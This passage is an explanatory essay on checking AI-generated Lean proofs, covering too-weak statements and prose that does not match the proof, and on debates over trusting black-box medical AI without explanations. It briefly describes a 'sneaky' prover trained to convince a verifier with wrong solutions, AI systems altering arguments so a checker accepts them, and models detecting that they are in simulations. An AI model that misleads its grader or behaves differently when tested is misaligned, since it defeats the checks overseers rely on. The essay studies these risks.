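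In mathematics, an error can make a formal statement too strong or too weak. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Somebody who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the intended one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the misstated version for every even number from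 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one.

A successful proof is therefore evidence against only one of these two mistakes. In 2026 a company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, because a missing group would make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence that no definition accidentally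 lets in too much.

Some papers come with a formal proof of a theorem other than their main one. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

### Yang–Mills theory

Pure Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, without the matter they act on. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the quantum version of this theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The proof does not cover the other half, the "mass gap", which is the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

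OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. A committee of five experts took on the Yang–Mills proof and withheld it from the public while they checked it. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version before the 1,147 written pages. This would let other mathematicians confirm that the proof was valid before they had the full explanation.

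The committee focused on the theorem's statement. In early November it was checking whether the definitions were standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal and informal versions agreed. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

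OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also criticized the submission for not properly crediting the earlier work it builds on, a fault that a proof-checking kernel cannot detect.

### The cost of the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform, which mobile phones and MRI scanners use, splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method needs about N log N operations for N samples. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the usual theoretical model, the minimum is about N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the Lean statement as short and readable. The statement defines an operation as a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the minimum as the smallest number of operations that gives the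 transform exactly. The statement matches the paper, although the Lean proof does not cover a further result about multiplying polynomials.

Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer and found no unfinished steps or extra assumptions. The rebuild took about four hours. The blogger also replaced the square root in the statement with a cube root, and the comparison correctly rejected the altered version. This control showed that the set-up had not accepted the real statement merely because it accepted everything. The blogger's check was not quite the strictest, because it did not use the official isolated environment or a second kernel.

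The checker could not test whether counting operations was a good measure of speed. The theorem leaves out the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs, and allows constants that may be huge or numerically delicate. Even without these problems, the saving for a signal with a million samples would be a factor of four or five at most, because log N is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

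### The prose beside the proof

An AI system often writes a proof in prose first and then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that the system can change the meaning of an argument to produce something Lean accepts. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose one.

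If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true even if the prose is wrong. But people read the prose to learn why the theorem is true, and like the reasons a chatbot gives after answering, it can be a poor account of what supports a correct answer. Anyone who wants to reuse the method has to check the prose separately.

### Training models to be checkable

Researchers have also tried to make prose solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them.

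The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, alongside a small one, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. Unlike training on human approval, this method relied on known right answers, so it could reward the helpful prover only when its solutions were both convincing and correct. That doesn't protect a reader outside training who doesn't know which role produced a solution.

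Mathematicians have since moved towards checking proofs with software that persuasive writing cannot influence. In September 2025 people still had to step in whenever an AI system from Math Inc. got stuck on a formal proof of the prime number theorem. Hales reports that by March 2026 the company had used AI to formalize the proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines. Such proofs are much harder to read than the school solutions of 2024, but this matters less when a proof assistant's kernel checks the proof and people only have to understand the statement being proved.

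### Tasks without such a check

No formula defines melanoma, so nobody can prove that a photograph shows one. A biopsy can settle the question, but it requires new evidence from the patient, beyond the answer itself. A prediction that a borrower will default can be checked only once the outcome is known, and if the bank refuses the loan, there will be no outcome to check. People can disagree about whether legal advice is good or a summary is fair even when they have all the facts. There is also no agreed formal statement of "this model is not trying to mislead its grader" that a proof checker could verify.

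Some parts of these tasks can be checked. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the document a chatbot cites, but not that it supports the chatbot's conclusion. Engineers can sometimes prove that a classifier's label will stay the same if a photograph becomes slightly brighter, but this doesn't show that the label is correct, since a classifier that calls every mole harmless would also meet that requirement. A proof that a car's braking system always stops in time has to assume how well the tyres grip the road. The program that checks the proof cannot check that assumption, which may be false on an icy road.

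## Whether proven reliability is enough without an explanation

For tasks without a proof to check, such as diagnosing melanoma, a good record in tests and trials is often the best evidence available. People disagree about whether that record justifies relying on a black box, meaning a system whose workings nobody can follow. Most of the dispute is about medicine. The case for relying on the record has three premises:

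1. Medicine rightly uses treatments that nobody fully understands, once trials have shown that they help.
2. An AI system is like such a treatment in the ways that matter.
3. The explanations that developers can add to a black box do little to show whether its answer is right.

If all three are true, a doctor may rely on a well-tested system without an explanation.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

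The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this case in 2019. As Grote (2023) explains in *The Allure of Simplicity*, London argues that medicine and machine learning both produce effective tools before anyone knows why they work, so hospitals should judge both kinds of tool the same way, preferably by randomized trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilizes mood.

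Medicine has also had persuasive explanations for treatments that did not work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of trials to show that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those who did not get the supplements.

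London thinks explanations are useful in some fields. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold, because they know the relevant causes well enough to calculate the loads. Medicine usually lacks such knowledge, so a trial is better evidence than a theory.

Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about decisions on individual patients. Instead of relying on explanations, they propose testing a system in as many different populations as possible (quoted in Holm 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*). The tests should show that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately.

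Few critics deny the first premise, but some object to what people infer from it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that developers don't have to choose between testing a model and explaining it, since they can do both. They add that an explanation can lead developers to discard an implausible model before a trial begins. For example, one pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. A readable rule exposed this fault without endangering anybody, whereas a trial could have exposed it only by sending some of those patients home.

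### Trust in the methods behind a system

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a broader view called computational reliabilism. Suppose a black box calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors are justified in believing its results if they come from a process that usually gives trustworthy ones. Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds of evidence for this:

- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data;
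- checks that the results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- a record of earlier successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

They define reliability by a comparison:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

Grote objects that this standard is very low, because a slight improvement on a bad system would meet it. If an old dose calculator is right 50% of the time and a new one 55%, the new one meets the standard, but no doctor should use it. Grote asks for minimum levels of accuracy and robustness, and for a procedure for assessing each kind of evidence. Without these, two hospitals could apply the four criteria to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

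Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, so better evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

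### Whether test results carry over to new conditions

The second premise is easier to challenge. Grote argues that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary patients if the trial included the relevant groups, although philosophers dispute how far. By contrast, an AI system can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients are different.

*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes such a failure. Google trained a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from sharp, well-lit photographs, and it was about 90% accurate. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system often could not read them and became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

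This failure is a reason to test more, but not to require explanations. The developers would not have learned about the lighting in the clinics from an explanation of how the network recognised disease in a clear photograph. London also wanted developers to test systems on varied data and keep checking them after release, so a single successful trial would not have satisfied him.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case that is harder for the reliability view. A toxic factory makes serious cancer more common in one postcode, so an algorithm correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis when a scan from there is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has disappeared, but the algorithm still gives the serious diagnosis. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Monitoring may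 not reveal the mistake, because nobody can see what would have happened to those patients without surgery.

Véliz and colleagues conclude that Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence would not reveal the overtreatment and that only randomized trials would. But a hospital would need a reason to start a new trial, and somebody who knew that the algorithm used postcodes would have one as soon as the factory closed. This is a strong argument for finding out what a model relies on, because people who know that can tell which changes in the world call for a new test. The information has to be faithful to the model, but it can describe the model as a whole without explaining any single diagnosis.

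The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Cinà and colleagues think a radiography machine is a better comparison than a drug. Hospitals let only specialists operate one, because the operator has to understand some of the ways it can fail.

Theunissen and Browning argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation", which covers who built the system, what data they used, how they tested it and who will keep checking it. For example, a doctor who knows that a melanoma detector was trained mainly on data from light-skinned patients will be more cautious about its answers for darker skin. This information helps doctors judge whether the test results apply to their own patients, although it does not show why the system gave any particular answer.

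### From an average to one patient

Grote also objects that a system's overall performance does not show that it is reliable in an individual case. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 95% of all patients but only 70% of those with a certain rare condition, who make up 2% of patients. The tool must then be right for about 95.5% of everyone else, so its poor performance on the rare condition barely lowers the overall figure. A doctor treating someone with that condition should not rely on the 95% figure.

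But an explanation of the tool's answer would not supply the right figure. The doctor needs test results for similar patients, or at least a warning that there are none. An explanation might help if it revealed that the answer depended on something unusual about this patient, and if the doctor could interpret it. Cinà and colleagues think this is more realistic for health records than for images. If an explanation cites a patient's glucose level, a doctor can consider whether that is a sensible reason, whereas a heat map on an image shows only where the model found its evidence.

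### What an approximate explanation can add

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case against post hoc explanations. A second algorithm usually generates them, so the reasons they give may not be the ones behind the black box's output. Users may therefore gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works.

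Durán and Jongsma add that when people use a second algorithm to explain the first, they still need a reason to trust the explanation. If the second algorithm indicates that a skin-cancer classifier used the shape of a mole, an appealing heat map is not enough reason to believe that the classifier did.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. An approximate explanation may likewise help a doctor predict how an AI system's answer would change if a patient's test results were different.

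Holm makes a similar comparison with the ideal gas law, a simplified account of how gases behave. The comparison is fair, but physicists have measured where the law works and where it fails. Users of a heat map rarely have such measurements, and several incompatible explanations may fit the same model equally well. Holm agrees that the real challenge is to make these explanations meet the standards of validated scientific models.

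Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system came with heat maps. The experts in that study were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other experiments with doctors have had mixed results, so this benefit depends on the task, the explanation and the doctor.

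This defence conflicts less with the reliability view than it seems to. If the reason for showing heat maps is that doctors do better with them, a trial can test that. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the maps, then keep them only if they help. The maps would be part of the tested system, so the result would stand even if they were unfaithful.

Hatherley and colleagues also object to holding AI to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased too. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts a doctor's explanation without question, but it gives no additional reason to believe a machine's.

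### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes, with or without explanations, since any simpler account of a black box must be wrong somewhere. According to Grote, Rudin also denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate, because developers can often make readable models just as accurate by using better data and choosing better inputs.

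Some evidence supports this when the data consist of a few meaningful facts about each patient. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods but was as easy to read as the scoring systems doctors already used.

The case is weaker for images. Grote examines a neural network that Rudin helped develop. It compares suspicious areas of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned, and doctors can see which areas it compared and how closely they matched. The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. It is unclear how the network would compare with one designed only for accuracy. It is only partly readable, since most of it is still an ordinary deep network.

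Grote nevertheless considers this the most promising approach, expecting such models to perform more consistently across hospitals. Tests can show whether they do. Babic and colleagues would not require readable models for every medical task, because that would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings. If a black box found 900 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable model found 870, the requirement would mean 30 fewer patients got an early diagnosis.

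London also emphasizes that people who can see which facts a readable model uses may mistake associations for causes. They may then use the model to choose treatments when it has been tested only on predicting outcomes.

### A screening tool and a power network

Comparing the breast-screening network from the MASAI trial with an imaginary AI controller for a country's power grid shows what each position requires in practice. The controller's worst failure would be a national blackout. Engineers could test its routine decisions but could not run a trial large enough to measure how often it caused blackouts.

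| Position | Screening network with a large trial | Controller whose worst failure nobody can trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good trials are enough | Use it in similar clinics and keep checking it | The decisive evidence is missing |
| Reliable methods are enough | Believe its results, but let doctors and patients decide what to do | Simulations and expert judgement count, but nobody has said how much is enough |
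| Approximate explanations help | Add them if radiologists do better with them | Explanations of routine decisions reveal little about an emergency |
| Models should be readable | Choose a readable model if it performs as well | Engineers could check its rules for emergencies, if a readable model can do the job |

An explanation of the screening network is optional if the purpose is to find cancers without raising more false alarms, because the trial measured that directly.

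For the controller, even a long record would be weak evidence. If the chance of a blackout were 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one would be about 90%. If the chance were 10% a year, the probability would still be about 35%. By the 3 ÷ n rule, it would take about 300 years without a blackout to support the claim that the yearly risk is below 1%.

An explanation would not necessarily fill the gap. A controller might give sensible reasons for thousands of routine decisions and still do something disastrous in conditions it had never met. London's example of the bridge suggests that we would instead need a way to calculate what the system will do in such conditions. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave under loads it has never carried, so they do not build hundreds of copies to see how many collapse. Grote notes that there is no widely accepted theory of why deep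 networks perform well on new data, so engineers cannot yet make comparable calculations for them.

Cinà and colleagues argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent loss of control, and that explainable AI is a useful tool against it. They are right about the limits of validation, but current explanations would not make the controller safe. The company could stage emergencies in a simulator, restrict what the controller can do, or leave it switched off. It is hard to show that a language model will never cause a rare disaster for the same reason, and the model may also detect that it is in a simulation.

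Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds the case against autonomous black boxes in medicine compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The screening network was not autonomous in this sense, because radiologists made the final decisions.

### When a person is owed a reason

People may need a reason for a decision even when the answer behind it is correct. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise oppose requiring explanations, make an exception for an AI system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets a dialysis machine when there are too few. They would use a readable model with rules set in advance, even if it was less accurate, because patients are entitled to a fair procedure. *"Just" accuracy?* also argues that fairness requires explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources, although it accepts London's point about the uncertainty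 of medical knowledge.

Disputes about ending treatment raise a similar problem. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, these disputes often arise partly from uncertainty about whether doctors are stopping treatment because it cannot work or because resources are limited. A more accurate prediction of survival would not remove that uncertainty.

The reason for a hospital's rule is different from the reason for a model's prediction. Suppose a hospital gives dialysis machines to the patients most likely to survive for a year and uses a black box to predict who they are. The hospital can state and defend this rule without explaining the black box, and a patient can argue that the rule is unfair. But to challenge the prediction, the patient needs to know what information the model used, because it may have included somebody else's blood test.

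Holm discusses a case in which a black box recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Knowing that the system is accurate does not help her understand why the surgery would be better than the alternatives, so Holm concludes that decisions shared between doctor and patient require an explanation. Durán and Jongsma would say that the problem is the lack of choice. They want such systems to rank several suitable treatments and doctors to discuss the risks and side effects with the patient.

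That would give the woman much of what she needs, since the likely results of each operation matter more to her than the network's calculations. But Véliz and colleagues warn that a recommendation can hide value judgements, such as how much pain is worth accepting for a longer life. Developers should therefore disclose what the ranking is designed to favour, which they can do without explaining every step of the calculation.

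Faithfulness matters more when somebody wants to challenge a decision or change its outcome. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens the manager's own role, but says there is no money for it. Lack of money would be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, someone told they were refused a loan because of "employment stability" might stay in a job for two years and be refused again if the model never used that information. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and argue that they often cannot guide people's plans or support judgements of blame.

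Babic and colleagues suggest letting people test how the system's output would change if their information were different. The loan applicant could enter two more years in the same job and see whether the decision changed. The result would come from the model itself, so it would accurately show the model's output for those inputs, at least until the bank updated the model.

Another question is who is responsible when a system causes harm. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. Explanations may not help much in finding the cause of an error. Babic and colleagues note that modern systems often combine several black boxes, so an investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations, each of which might be misleading. Records of the inputs, the software version, the tests and the warnings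 from staff would often be more useful. If a clinic kept using an eye-disease detector after nurses had reported that it could not read their photographs, investigators could hold the clinic responsible without knowing how the network worked.
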